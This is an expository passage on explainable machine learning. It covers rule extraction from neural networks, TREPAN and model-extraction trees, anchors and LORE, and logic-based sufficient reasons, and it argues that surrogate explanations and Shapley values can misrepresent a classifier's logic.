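A unit in a neural network multiplies each of its inputs by a weight and adds up the results. In the simplest networks, it then fires, meaning that it outputs 1 instead of 0, if the total reaches a threshold. Suppose a unit has three inputs that are each 0 or 1, and it fires when 2a + 2b + c is at least 3. There are only eight cases to check:

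| a | b | c | Total | Fires? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | No |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | No |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | No |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | Yes |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | Yes |

The unit fires when any two or more of the three inputs are 1, so c counts as much as a and b, although its weight is half as large. When all three inputs are 1 and the baseline is 0, the Shapley values for the total are 2, 2 and 1, which makes c look less important than it is. The Shapley values for the decision are a third each, whether firing takes one input, two or all three.

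As with the spam filter, a different threshold gives a different rule:

| Threshold | Rule |
|---|---|
| 1 | a or b or c |
| 2 | a or b |
| 3 | At least two of a, b and c |
| 4 | a and b |
| 5 | a and b and c |

With a threshold of 2 or 4, c has no effect at all.

Larger units have too many cases to list. An early method called SUBSET searches for sets of inputs whose weights are large enough to guarantee that the unit fires. For the unit above, it would find three sets: a and b, a and c, and b and c. But a unit with n inputs has up to 2ⁿ sets, and the resulting rules are repetitive. If a unit fires whenever any five of its ten inputs are on, SUBSET needs 252 rules to describe it.

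In *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks* (1991), Towell and Shavlik searched for rules of the form "at least N of these M conditions". Their method groups inputs with similar weights, replaces each weight with its group's average, and deletes any group that cannot affect whether the unit fires. In their example, three inputs (A, C and F) have weights of about 6.1, four others have weights of about 1.1, and the unit fires only if the total exceeds 10.9. Two of the large weights add up to 12.2, which is enough. One large weight and all four small ones add up to only 10.5, so the small ones never matter. The rule is "at least two of A, C and F".

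A small weight can therefore have no effect, as in this example, or as much effect as a large one, as c does in the two-of-three unit. Towell and Shavlik's method would probably not find the short rule for that unit. It would put c in a separate group because c's weight is too far from the others, and it often leaves the rule as a weighted sum when several groups remain.

Towell and Shavlik tested the method on two tasks: recognising two kinds of site in DNA. On new sequences, the extracted rules made no more mistakes than the networks, while the rules from SUBSET made more. The rules for one task replaced a network of 3,000 links, although they admit that the rules are "somewhat murky", and several are still weighted sums.

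This approach assumes that every unit is almost fully on or off, and that each unit has a meaning people can name. Both assumptions held because the researchers had built the networks from biologists' rules before training them, but they fail for networks that start from random weights, as most do. Later methods, such as DeepRED, fit a decision tree to each unit and merge the trees layer by layer, but El Mekkaoui and colleagues report that DeepRED's running time grows exponentially with network depth.

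*Towards Interpretable ANNs* (2020) exactly converts networks with rectified linear units, a common type of unit, into decision trees. However, a single test in these trees can be a long weighted sum of inputs. The study treats fidelity and transparency as a trade-off and examines when a simple pedagogical method is preferable.

### Learning from the network's answers

TREPAN, the tree-building algorithm of Craven and Shavlik, needs only the network's answers. It works as follows:

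1. Ask the network to classify the training cases, and start with a tree that has a single leaf.
2. Choose the leaf where another test could improve the tree's fidelity the most.
3. Invent more cases that would reach this leaf and ask the network to classify them, until there are at least 1,000 cases to learn from.
4. Find the best test on a single feature, then try to improve it by turning it into an "at least m of n" test.
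5. Replace the leaf with this test, add a new leaf for each outcome, and return to step 2.

In step 2, TREPAN gives each leaf the priority

share of cases that reach the leaf × (1 − fidelity at the leaf)

A leaf that receives 40% of cases and agrees with the network on 90% of them gets a score of 0.04. A leaf that receives 10% of cases and agrees on half of them gets 0.05, so TREPAN expands it first even though it receives fewer cases.

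Step 3 is TREPAN's main advantage over an ordinary tree-learning algorithm, which has fewer cases to learn from at each successive level. One of Craven and Shavlik's data sets contained 303 heart patients. If four levels of tests divided them evenly, each branch would have only about 19 patients left, whereas TREPAN can always generate more cases and use the network to label them. But it picks each feature's value separately, according to how common the value is in the training data, so part of the tree may describe cases that never occur.

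Step 4 keeps the trees small. For the two-of-three unit, TREPAN could start by testing a, then extend the test to "both a and b" and finally to "at least two of a, b and c". An ordinary tree needs five tests to express the same rule.

TREPAN stops expanding a leaf once it is 95% confident that the network gives the same class to at least 95% of the cases there. The user can also limit the number of tests, which Craven and Shavlik set to 15. They tested TREPAN on four data sets:

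| | Heart disease | Promoters (DNA) | Protein coding (DNA) | Votes in Congress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity to the network | 94.1% | 85.7% | 92.4% | 95.9% |
| Average number of tests | 11.8 | 9.2 | 10.0 | 11.2 |
| Accuracy of the network | 84.5% | 90.6% | 94.1% | 92.2% |
| Accuracy of the TREPAN tree | 81.8% | 87.6% | 91.4% | 90.8% |
| Accuracy of an ordinary tree | 71.0% | 84.4% | 90.3% | 89.2% |

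The ordinary trees come from C4.5, a standard algorithm that learns from the data without a network. On the protein-coding task, C4.5's tree used 155 tests and did slightly worse than TREPAN's, which used ten.

On the promoter dataset, the TREPAN tree and the network disagreed on about one sequence in seven. Craven and Shavlik still describe their trees as close approximations. They also argue that the trees are comprehensible, but they measured comprehensibility by counting tests and symbols, not by asking people to read the trees.

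### A tree with a guarantee

Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, used the same general approach with a better source of invented cases. They first fit the training data with a mixture of bell curves, which captures some of the links between features. Before adding each test, their algorithm uses this mixture to draw new cases that satisfy all the conditions on the path so far.

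They also prove a guarantee. Let T* be the tree that the procedure would grow if it could ask unlimited questions, and T the tree that it grows with n questions per test. Under mild conditions, for any small ε and δ there is an n large enough that

Pr[T(x) = T*(x)] ≥ 1 − ε

with probability at least 1 − δ. This rules out bad luck with the sample as a lasting source of error. It does not guarantee that T* agrees with the classifier. If the tree may contain only one ordinary test, for example, the best it can do for the two-of-three unit is to test a single input, which gives the wrong answer in two of the eight cases no matter how many questions it asks.

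Fidelity was fairly high. On six classification problems, the extracted trees had F1 scores between 0.842 and 0.997 relative to the original model. CART, another standard tree algorithm, learned from the same model's answers on the training cases and scored lower on all six, between 0.818 and 0.967.

One of the extracted trees described a random forest that Bastani and colleagues had trained to predict the risk of type 2 diabetes from medical records. The tree classified patients over 50 with high cholesterol as low risk if they had any of several unrelated diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection. A physician suggested that these patients had probably seen a doctor recently, who may have advised them on how to avoid diabetes. Relying on the forest's predictions would therefore direct help away from patients who needed it. The diagnoses mattered only within this group, so none was among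 the forest's 40 most influential features, and a list of important features would have missed the pattern.

### What a short description costs

*Interpretability via Model Extraction* (2017), by the same researchers, describes trees extracted from a program that balances a pole on a moving cart. A tree with seven nodes reduces to one rule, which moves the cart right if the pole's velocity is at least −0.286 and its angle is at least −0.071, and left otherwise. The rule is easy to remember, but using it to control the cart earned a reward of 152, compared with 190 for a tree with 31 nodes and 200 for the original program.

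Descriptions of more complicated classifiers can become much longer. Craven and Shavlik note that some networks may need very large trees for high fidelity. They also note that earlier methods, which could only join conditions with "and", typically produced rule sets far too complex to understand. The survey *Demystifying Deep Neural Networks Through Interpretation* (2020) warns that the rules for a deep network's decision can be very complicated.

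Extracted trees can also vary from one run to the next. Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from the same diabetes forest and compared the tests at corresponding positions. With 20,000 questions per test, 67% of these tests were identical on average. The figure was 25% for an older method called "born-again trees". Trees with different tests can still make similar predictions, but two auditors who received different trees might disagree about which features the forest relies on.

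A rule can have high average fidelity and still make serious errors. If a lender's classifier approves 90% of applicants, the rule "approve everyone" has a fidelity of 90% but is wrong about every refusal. This is one reason to report F1 scores, as Bastani and colleagues do, or fidelity for each class separately.

Even people who read a surrogate correctly can reach false conclusions about the classifier. Bastani and colleagues took four questions from their user study and compared each surrogate's answers with those of the diabetes forest. Their tree matched the forest on all four, but a rule list extracted with another method matched it on only three. In the shorter paper, they trained ten forests to predict students' grades, with gender as one of the features. Gender appeared in seven of the ten extracted trees. In the three forests whose trees omitted gender, it still changed the predicted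 grade by an average of 0.25 points out of 20, so a model may use a feature that is missing from its small extracted tree.

### Training a readable model instead

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that people should not use surrogates for important decisions. A surrogate that always agreed with the classifier could replace it. A surrogate that agrees in only 90% of cases gives a wrong explanation in the other 10%, and a person who receives an explanation usually cannot tell whether theirs is one of the wrong ones.

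A surrogate can also agree with a classifier while using different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race contributed to the model's predictions, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But COMPAS may use only features correlated with race, such as age and criminal history. The linear model would then summarise COMPAS's predictions accurately without describing how COMPAS makes them.

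Rudin's alternative is to train a model that people can read from the start. She calls it a myth that such models are less accurate on data with meaningful features, such as age or income. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, yet three if-then rules about age and past crimes predict arrests about as accurately. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, different algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1% on the same data. Interpretable results helped the team find errors in the data, and correcting them improved accuracy more than changing the algorithm did. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a policy Rudin has proposed on this basis, that nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision unless they can prove that no readable model is similarly accurate.

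Craven and Shavlik's results only partly fit this argument. Their networks were 3 to 13.5 percentage points more accurate than the ordinary trees, so choosing a readable model would have meant more errors. But the TREPAN trees were within 3 points of the networks. A hospital could have trained a network, extracted a tree, and used the tree to make the decisions. The tree's rules would then be the actual decision rules, and fidelity to the network would no longer matter. Algorithms for learning trees and rules have also improved since 1995.

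The claim that a perfect explanation would make the classifier unnecessary has an exception. A tree converted exactly from a network has perfect fidelity but may be as hard to read as the network. The claim also applies only to descriptions of a whole classifier. A statement about one decision, such as which changes would have got Loan 4 approved, can be exactly true without replacing the model.

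Some philosophers reply that explanations don't need perfect fidelity. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, points out that scientists routinely distort their models on purpose, as when physicists ignore friction. *Understanding Idealization and Explainable AI* similarly argues for treating explanation systems as idealised scientific models, which can provide real understanding although they misrepresent what they describe. Páez, in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, extends the defence to very simple surrogates, comparing them to the toy models scientists use to understand complex phenomena.

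This is a good reply for developers who want to understand a classifier's general behaviour. But physicists usually know when friction is too large to ignore, while a user cannot tell from a single fidelity figure where a surrogate fails. Sullivan accepts that some explanations are deceptive and tries to separate them from legitimate idealisations. A rule that is right about most other people is little help to a refused applicant, and Rudin's objection still applies.

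### Finding terms for images and text

Rudin limits her claim about accuracy to data with meaningful features, and rule extraction has a similar limit. "Income below £30,000" means the same thing for every applicant, but the meaning of "pixel 400 is dark" changes from photograph to photograph because the object may be in a different place. Suppose a classifier detects a vertical line three pixels tall anywhere in an image of 28 by 28 pixels. A rule written in terms of pixels has to list 728 possible positions, while a rule that can use the term "contains a vertical line" needs only one condition.

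A map of the pixels a network uses does not provide the terms of a decision rule. Rudin shows two such maps for a photograph of a dog, one for the class "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". They look almost the same, although the network must use the highlighted pixels differently for the two classes.

A single word has more meaning than a single pixel, but that meaning depends on the words around it. A rule that only checks which words are present cannot distinguish "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog", and it may count "bad" against a film that a reviewer called "not bad". A rule for text therefore needs conditions on the order and combination of words, and there are far more possible orders and combinations than words.

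One solution is to write rules in terms of patterns that the network has learned. Tree-View, one of the methods in El Mekkaoui and colleagues' review, builds a decision tree from a network's internal variables instead of its inputs. Rules might also use the visual concepts that Visser and colleagues extracted in 2026, although their study does not combine these concepts into rules.

Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) extracted rules from GPT-2 small, an early language model, in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*. They studied its attention heads, the parts that bring information from earlier words to the current one. For each head, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits the head's activity into many internal features, only a few of which are active at once. These features are patterns inside the model, unlike the features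 of a loan application. Researchers usually interpret an internal feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly and guessing what they have in common. Friedman and colleagues instead looked for rules that predict when the feature is active.

Their rules combine two numbers. The attention score measures how strongly the current word draws on an earlier word, and the value score measures how much that earlier word then raises or lowers the internal feature's activity. This leads to three kinds of rule:

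- In a skip-gram rule, an earlier word and the current word together activate the feature. One feature responds to "then" if "If" came earlier.
- In an absence rule, another earlier word prevents this. One feature responds to "com" after "://", as in a web address, unless the text contains "twitter".
- In a counting rule, the number of occurrences matters. One feature tends to be more active when "games" appears several times.

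The absence rule works because a head divides a fixed amount of attention among the earlier words. "Twitter" has a higher attention score than "://" (0.097 versus 0.079), so it takes attention away from "://", and its own value score is slightly negative. People who read only the texts that activate this feature would probably miss the exception, because those texts do not contain "twitter".

Each rule set has about 600 million possible pairs of the model's internal features to check. Friedman and colleagues narrowed these to 10,000 and ranked them by their weights or by a gradient, so a kind of importance score helped select the rules. About 100 skip-gram rules described most features well, though the fit was worse in later layers. Even in the first layer, more than a quarter of the features had an absence rule, in which a distracting word reduces the feature's activity. To test these rules,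 the researchers added the distracting word to texts that activated the feature, and the activity fell further with each copy.

The test of the skip-gram rules was fairly easy. It compared the texts that activated a feature most with random texts that did not activate it, and few random texts come close to satisfying a rule. A rule that left out the exception for "twitter" could therefore still get a high score. The researchers acknowledge that this kind of test is better at detecting rules that are too narrow than rules that are too broad.

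The rules also describe only parts of the model, not how the whole model predicts the next word. They leave out the layers between the attention heads, and the researchers have not yet worked out how features from different heads and layers combine. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, and each autoencoder had room for 2,048 features. At 100 rules per feature, a description of the attention heads alone could have 29 million rules.

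## What does an if-then rule for a single decision guarantee?

A rule for one decision can be much shorter than a description of a whole classifier, because it only has to hold for similar cases. But the reader needs to know which cases count as similar, and LIME does not provide this information, as its inventors pointed out in *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018). Their example is a neural network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. For the sentence "This movie is not bad", LIME gives the word "not" a positive score. A reader might then expect "not" to count as positive in other reviews, but it does not in one that calls a film "not good".

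The researchers call this problem unclear coverage. LIME's formula describes the classifier near one case, but the scores do not show how far from that case the formula applies. *Nothing Else Matters* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), an earlier paper by the same researchers, notes that the formula may also fit some parts of this neighbourhood better than others.

Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, measured such differences on artificial data with two features. A neural network gave two classes nearly equal probabilities in each of the 50 cases to explain. For each case, Burger generated thousands of altered copies and fitted a simple formula to imitate the network. The average squared difference between the formula's probabilities and the network's was 0.054 over all the copies, but 0.109 over those closest to the case. Only about 4% of the copies were that close,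 so errors there hardly affected the overall figure. LIME gives more weight to closer copies, which should reduce the problem, but a good overall fit does not rule out a poor fit near the case.

### Anchors

Ribeiro and colleagues address this with the anchor, an if-then rule whose conditions define where it applies. In the film example, if a sentence contains both "not" and "bad", the network almost always predicts "positive". If either word is missing, the reader can conclude nothing from the rule. For numerical features, *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) describes an anchor as a box around the case, with explicit limits, so a reader can easily check whether another case is inside.

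Suppose f is the classifier, x is the case to explain, and A is a rule that x satisfies. The method makes altered copies z of the case that also satisfy A, and defines

precision(A) = share of these copies for which f(z) = f(x)

The rule is an anchor if its precision is at least τ, which the researchers set to 0.95. The method can only estimate precision from a sample, so it requires

P(precision(A) ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ

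The paper sets δ = 0.05, which gives 95% confidence that at least 95% of the copies that satisfy the rule get the same class. Among the rules that pass, the method looks for the one with the largest coverage, the share of all copies that satisfy the rule.

The spam filter from earlier sections gives an email 1 point for "free" alone, 2 for "prize" alone and 6 for both. Suppose the email to explain contains both words, and each word appears independently in half of the copies. The provider then blocks these shares of the copies:

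| Threshold | All copies | Copies with "free" | Copies with "prize" | Copies with both | Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 100% | 100% | 100% | "free", or "prize" |
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% | "prize" |
| 5 | 25% | 50% | 50% | 100% | "free" and "prize" |

The Shapley values are 2.5 and 3.5 at all three thresholds, but the anchors differ. At a threshold of 1, either word alone is an anchor, and the method reports only one of them. If it reports "free", the sender might delete that word and find that the provider still blocks the email because of "prize".

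### How the search works

A case with twelve features has 4,096 possible rules, even if each feature can contribute only one condition. The basic search therefore builds a rule step by step:

1. Start with an empty rule, which applies to every case.
2. Create candidates by adding one condition to the current rule.
3. Estimate the candidates' precision by running the classifier on altered copies.
4. Keep the most precise candidate. If it is not yet an anchor, return to step 2.

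Step 3 takes the most time. Ribeiro and colleagues treat it like choosing between slot machines with unknown odds, where a copy that gets the same class as the original case counts as a win. Their algorithm keeps a lower and an upper limit for each candidate's precision. It repeatedly draws one copy for the leader, which is the candidate with the highest estimated precision, and one for the rival with the highest upper limit. It stops when the rival's upper limit is no more than 0.1 above the leader's lower limit. For example, if the leader's precision is between 0.85 and 0.94 and the rival's is between 0.70 and 0.97, the gap is 0.12 and sampling continues. The algorithm draws few copies for candidates that are clearly worse.

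A search that keeps only one rule cannot undo a bad choice, and it tends to find a short rule, which isn't always the one with the largest coverage. The final version therefore uses a beam search, which keeps the ten best candidates at each step. Adding conditions to a rule can never increase its coverage, so the search drops any candidate that covers no more than the best anchor found so far. A rule that lists every feature value of the case is an anchor, although a useless one, so the search always ends.

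Anchors took between a few seconds and a few minutes in 2018, but large language models take longer to process each sample. In *MAnchors*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2025) needed an average of 513 seconds to explain one decision by Llama 3 8B about whether a text was positive. They reduced this to 59 seconds by reusing unfinished rules from similar texts. If the stored rule contains "best", for example, their method might replace it with "nice" from the new text, then add conditions until the rule is precise enough. The average rule grew from 4.3 to 5.4 conditions, and coverage fell from 10% to 9%.

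### Rules for loans and reoffending

Ribeiro and colleagues published several anchors for models that each combine 400 decision trees. Two of them concern Lending Club loans:

- If the applicant's FICO credit score is 649 or lower, predict a bad loan.
- If the FICO score is between 649 and 699 and the loan is between $5,400 and $10,000, predict a good loan.

These rules contain the cut-offs that importance scores leave out. But an applicant with a score of 640 who sees only the rule for bad loans cannot tell whether 660 would be enough, because that rule does not apply above 649. The other rule suggests that 660 would be enough for an $8,000 loan, but it explains a different applicant's prediction.

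Another model predicted whether released prisoners would be arrested again. One of the anchors for its "re-arrested" predictions included being male, black and unmarried. The researchers conclude that using this model for bail decisions would be unfair.

"Anchors: High-Precision Model-Agnostic Explanations" reports two tests of the rules on new people, one with simulated users who applied each explanation mechanically and one with 26 students. Across three data sets and three types of model, the anchors' average precision was between 93.4% and 99.7%. Simulated users who applied LIME's formula to everyone were right only 65.7% to 81.0% of the time. However, the average anchor covered between 1.1% and 28.6% of people, so most rules did not apply to most people. Choosing anchors that complement each other increased coverage. For one of the models that predicted reoffending, ten such anchors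 covered about half of the people, compared with 4.8% for an average single anchor.

### Rules for reversing the decision

Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018), in *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*, present LORE, which returns a rule for the decision together with rules for reversing it. LORE first creates artificial cases with a genetic algorithm, a search modelled on evolution. It starts with identical copies of the applicant, exchanges values between them, changes some values at random, and selects the copies with the highest fitness:

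fitness(z) = [f(z) = f(x)] + 1 − d(x, z) − [z = x]

Each square bracket is 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if not, and d is a distance between 0 and 1. A copy therefore has high fitness if it is close to the applicant but not identical and gets the same decision. A second run searches for close cases that get the other decision. Using both kinds of cases avoids the missing contrasts that State and colleagues found with local trees.

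LORE then trains a decision tree on these cases. In the researchers' example, the tree refuses a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800, because the applicant is a clerk aged 25 or under with an income of 900 or less. Four paths through the tree lead to approval:

| Path to approval | Conditions the applicant fails |
|---|---|
| Aged 25 or under, clerk, income above 900 | 1 |
| Aged over 17 and up to 25, other job | 1 |
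| Aged over 25, other job, income up to 1,500 | 2 |
| Aged over 25, income above 1,500 | 2 |

LORE keeps the paths with the fewest failed conditions, so it suggests either an income above 900 or a different job, and treats the two changes as equally small.

Guidotti and colleagues measured how often the simple models built by LORE and LIME gave the applicant the same decision as the classifier, using three data sets and three types of classifier. LORE matched the classifier more often in six of the nine comparisons and LIME in three, two of which involved neural networks. For random forests on census data, LORE's tree agreed with the classifier for only 90% of people, so Rudin's objection to surrogates applies to the other 10%.

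LORE's rules were about as precise as anchors and covered more cases. They also varied less when the researchers ran each method ten times on the same case. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between the features in the ten rules was 0.82 for LORE and 0.32 for anchors in the comparison with the largest gap, and 0.71 and 0.70 in the one with the smallest. The two methods can also give different reasons for the same decision. For one person in the German Credit data, both rules included credit history, but LORE added the loan amount, housing and other debtors, while the anchor added the length of the loan.

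LORE's rules for reversing a decision were much less reliable. When the researchers changed a case just enough to satisfy such a rule, the classifier gave the same decision as LORE's tree only 59% of the time. Like REASONX's closest cases, the changed case lies just past one of the tree's cut-offs. LORE therefore gives applicants more specific advice than an anchor does, but following it would often not reverse the decision.

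### What the 95% refers to

An anchor's guarantee covers altered copies, so it depends on how those copies are made. Suppose the spam filter's threshold is 5 and "free" appears in 96% of the copies instead of half. "Prize" alone then has a precision of 96% and becomes the anchor. If most real emails with "prize" do not contain "free", the rule will be wrong about most of them.

For tables of data, Ribeiro and colleagues took real records and replaced only the values that the rule fixes, which probably helps explain why their rules worked so well on new people. This method can still produce impossible combinations, for example if the rule requires "husband" and the rest of the record comes from a woman. Adding random noise to every value is riskier. When Burger did this to census records, about 73% of the copies broke a physical constraint, for example by having negative working hours. For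 images, Ribeiro and colleagues pasted the anchor's segments onto other pictures, so the guarantee applies to composites that would not occur as real photographs.

*Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) tested anchors on decision trees, for which it is possible to calculate precision exactly. The calculation treated every combination of feature values as equally likely. Anchors that were supposed to be at least 95% precise had these averages on three of the data sets:

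| Data set | Copies based on the data | All values equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| Census income | 76.8% | 93.7% |
| Dermatology | 32.9% | 87.2% |
| Texture | 32.2% | 31.6% |

On the census and dermatology data, most of the shortfall disappeared when the anchors used the same distribution as the test. The texture result did not improve, so a mismatch between distributions cannot be the only problem.

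Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, looked for any possible input that satisfied an anchor but got a different class. They found one for 99.7% of anchors on German Credit, 80.5% on census data and 3.0% on Lending Club loans. This test is stricter than the guarantee, since a 95% rule may have exceptions and some of the inputs could never occur in practice. But exceptions can also be real cases. One anchor explaining why a model classified a pit viper as a reptile included the conditions that the animal has no hair, milk or fins. A toad in the same data set also satisfied the rule, and the model classified it as an amphibian.

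*Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2022) used background knowledge to exclude impossible inputs. Even then, some anchors had exceptions, and most of those without exceptions contained unnecessary conditions. An unnecessary condition can mislead people about what the classifier uses. In a test on text, *A Sea of Words* (2022) found the word "indie", which the model ignored, in four anchors. The likely cause is the search procedure, because an exhaustive search cannot produce an anchor containing a word the model ignores.

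### Long rules and conflicting rules

Anchors are least helpful for cases close to the decision boundary. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a man whom the model gave a 57% probability of earning more than $50,000. Almost any change to his record would have changed the prediction, so the anchor needed nine of his twelve features, including his age group, race, education and occupation. It applied to hardly anyone else and showed little except that the case was borderline. The researchers suggest LIME may be more useful here, although its coverage is still unclear. For a lender, these borderline cases include the refused applicants who were closest to approval.

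Two anchors can also apply to the same case and predict different classes. Suppose each covers 1,000 cases with a precision of 95%. Each can be wrong about 50 cases, so the rules can contradict each other on up to 100. Ribeiro and colleagues considered such conflicts unlikely in practice. Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025), in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, repeated Ribeiro and colleagues' experiments and found conflicting anchors for all twelve combinations of data set and model. Between 0.25% and 9.4% of the pairs of rules with opposite predictions overlapped, meaning that some possible input satisfied both rules, whether or not it was in the data.

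Ribeiro and colleagues suggest warning the user about a conflict and perhaps requiring higher precision. A higher precision threshold leaves less room for contradictions, but the rules may need more conditions and cover fewer people. Only a precision of 100% excludes exceptions. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves that any lower precision is compatible with any behaviour near the case if the classifier can be a decision tree of unlimited depth.

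## Do importance scores agree with the classifier's logic?

The rules of logic-based explanation have no exceptions, because researchers prove them from the classifier itself rather than estimating them from altered copies of the input, as with anchors. The central concept is the sufficient reason, a minimal set of feature values that fixes the decision whatever the other features are.

Suppose the classifier κ gives the case v the decision κ(v). A set S of features is sufficient if

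for every input x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in S, then κ(x) = κ(v)

A sufficient set of features S is a sufficient reason if removing any one feature from S would make S insufficient. "Smallest" therefore means only that S contains no unnecessary features. The same case may have another sufficient reason with fewer features.

A set C of features is a change set if some input that differs from v only in those features gets a different decision from v, and no smaller subset of C has this property. Unlike in the earlier definition, a feature may take any of its possible values, so a change set specifies which features to change but not what to change them to.

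The logic-based literature calls sufficient reasons "abductive explanations" and change sets "contrastive explanations". The second name is a little confusing, because any other decision counts as a change, not just a specific alternative (a foil). In *Why this and not that?*, Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues (2025) come closer to a contrastive question by computing causes for both the fact and the foil and comparing them.

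### Every reason meets every change set

Take the spam filter again, with an email that contains both "free" and "prize":

| Threshold | Sufficient reasons | Change sets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | {"free"} and {"prize"} | {"free", "prize"} |
| 2 | {"prize"} | {"prize"} |
| 5 | {"free", "prize"} | {"free"} and {"prize"} |

In each row, every sufficient reason shares at least one word with every change set. This is true of any classifier. If a sufficient reason and a change set had no feature in common, altering the change set would have to change the decision, but the intact sufficient reason would keep it the same, which is impossible.

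The connection also lets people compute either kind of set from the other. A set of features is a sufficient reason exactly when it contains at least one feature from every change set and would no longer do so if any feature were removed. The same is true if "sufficient reason" and "change set" are swapped. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) derived this from a known result about contradictory sets of logical formulas.

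Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021), in *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees*, give an example with four features. Their tree recognises Cattleya orchids by whether a plant has fragrant flowers, has one or two leaves, has large flowers, and is sympodial, which is a pattern of growth. For a plant with all four properties, the change sets are

- sympodial
- fragrant and leaves
- fragrant and large.

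Every sufficient reason must therefore include "sympodial" and at least one feature from each of the other two change sets. "Fragrant" alone covers both sets, as do "leaves" and "large" together, so the two sufficient reasons are "sympodial" with "fragrant", and "sympodial" with "leaves" and "large".

The tree tests all four features before it classifies this plant, so its path has four conditions where two would be enough. Some superfluous conditions are unavoidable. With a threshold of 1, the spam filter blocks any email that contains "free" or "prize", and a tree for this rule has to test one of the words first. If it tests "free" first, the path for an email that contains only "prize" includes the condition that "free" is absent. That condition is superfluous, because "prize" is enough to block the email. If the tree tests "prize" first, the path for an email that contains only "free"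 has a superfluous condition instead.

### What exact reasons cost

For a decision tree, finding one sufficient reason is quick. The algorithm starts with the conditions on the path and tries dropping each one, restoring it if the decision is no longer certain. Finding a sufficient reason with the fewest features is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. Computing all the change sets is fast, but listing all the sufficient reasons may be impossible because there can be too many. Audemard and colleagues found 482,185,073,664 sufficient reasons for one image of a handwritten digit, and some of them had few pixels in common.

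The difference was just as large for loan data whose features were yes/no tests, such as whether a number is above a cut-off. The median number of sufficient reasons per case was about 459 trillion, while the median number of change sets was 157. A typical sufficient reason had 16 conditions and a typical change set had three. A lender who gave an applicant an exact rule would typically be choosing one long rule from trillions.

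*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) cites fast algorithms for finding one sufficient reason for some other classifiers, including linear and naive Bayes classifiers. For a linear model, the algorithm calculates how far each feature could move the score towards the threshold, then fixes the features with the largest effects until the rest together cannot move the score to the threshold.

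Finding even one sufficient reason is hard for random forests, boosted trees, and decision lists, which are ordered lists of if-then rules. Decision lists are easy to read, so even a readable model can require a lot of computation to find exact reasons. This is because a proof of sufficiency must cover every combination of values for the remaining features. Researchers therefore translate the classifier into logical formulas and run an automated solver on them.

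One way to find a smallest sufficient reason for a neural network's prediction is to find the change sets, then compute a smallest set that includes at least one feature from each. According to *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023), this is often more efficient than searching for the reason directly.

### A zero for the only feature that counts

Exact reasons can also be used to test importance scores. A feature is "relevant" to a decision if it belongs to at least one sufficient reason or, equivalently, to at least one change set. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) showed that exact Shapley values can fail this test in the two ways seen earlier. They can be zero for a relevant feature, or higher for an irrelevant feature than for a relevant one.

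Létoffé and colleagues' simplest example is a tree with two yes/no features. It outputs 1 if x₁ = 1. If x₁ = 0, it outputs −1/2 when x₂ = 0 and 3/2 when x₂ = 1. The case to explain is (1, 1), where the output is 1. Fixing x₁ at 1 guarantees this output, and the output can change only if x₁ changes. So x₁ is the only sufficient reason and the only change set, and x₂ is irrelevant.

SHAP uses the average output when only some of the features are known. If all four inputs are equally likely, these averages are:

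| Known features | Possible outputs | Average |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1/2, 3/2, 1, 1 | 3/4 |
| x₁ | 1, 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 3/2, 1 | 5/4 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

With two features there are two orders, so each SHAP score is the average of two steps:

score of x₁ = ½ (1 − 3/4) + ½ (1 − 5/4) = 0

score of x₂ = ½ (5/4 − 3/4) + ½ (1 − 1) = 0.25

Learning that x₁ = 1 raises the average output by 1/4 if x₂ is unknown and lowers it by 1/4 if x₂ is known. These changes cancel out, so x₁ gets a score of 0 even though it determines the output. The irrelevant feature, x₂, gets the whole difference between the average output of 3/4 and the actual output of 1.

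The exact zero depends on the numbers in the tree. If the output for x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1 were 5/2 instead of 3/2, the scores would be −0.375 and 0.375, although x₁ would still be the only relevant feature. The example therefore proves that such zeros can happen, but not that they are common. It also shows that changing the outputs for quite different inputs can change the scores without changing the reasons for this output. Létoffé and colleagues construct the same failure in a model with continuous features and a continuous output, so it is not limited to trees.

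They conclude that researchers should reassess the most important findings of the many publications that rely on SHAP. This conclusion goes further than constructed examples can support, because the examples do not show how often real findings are affected.

### What "important" means

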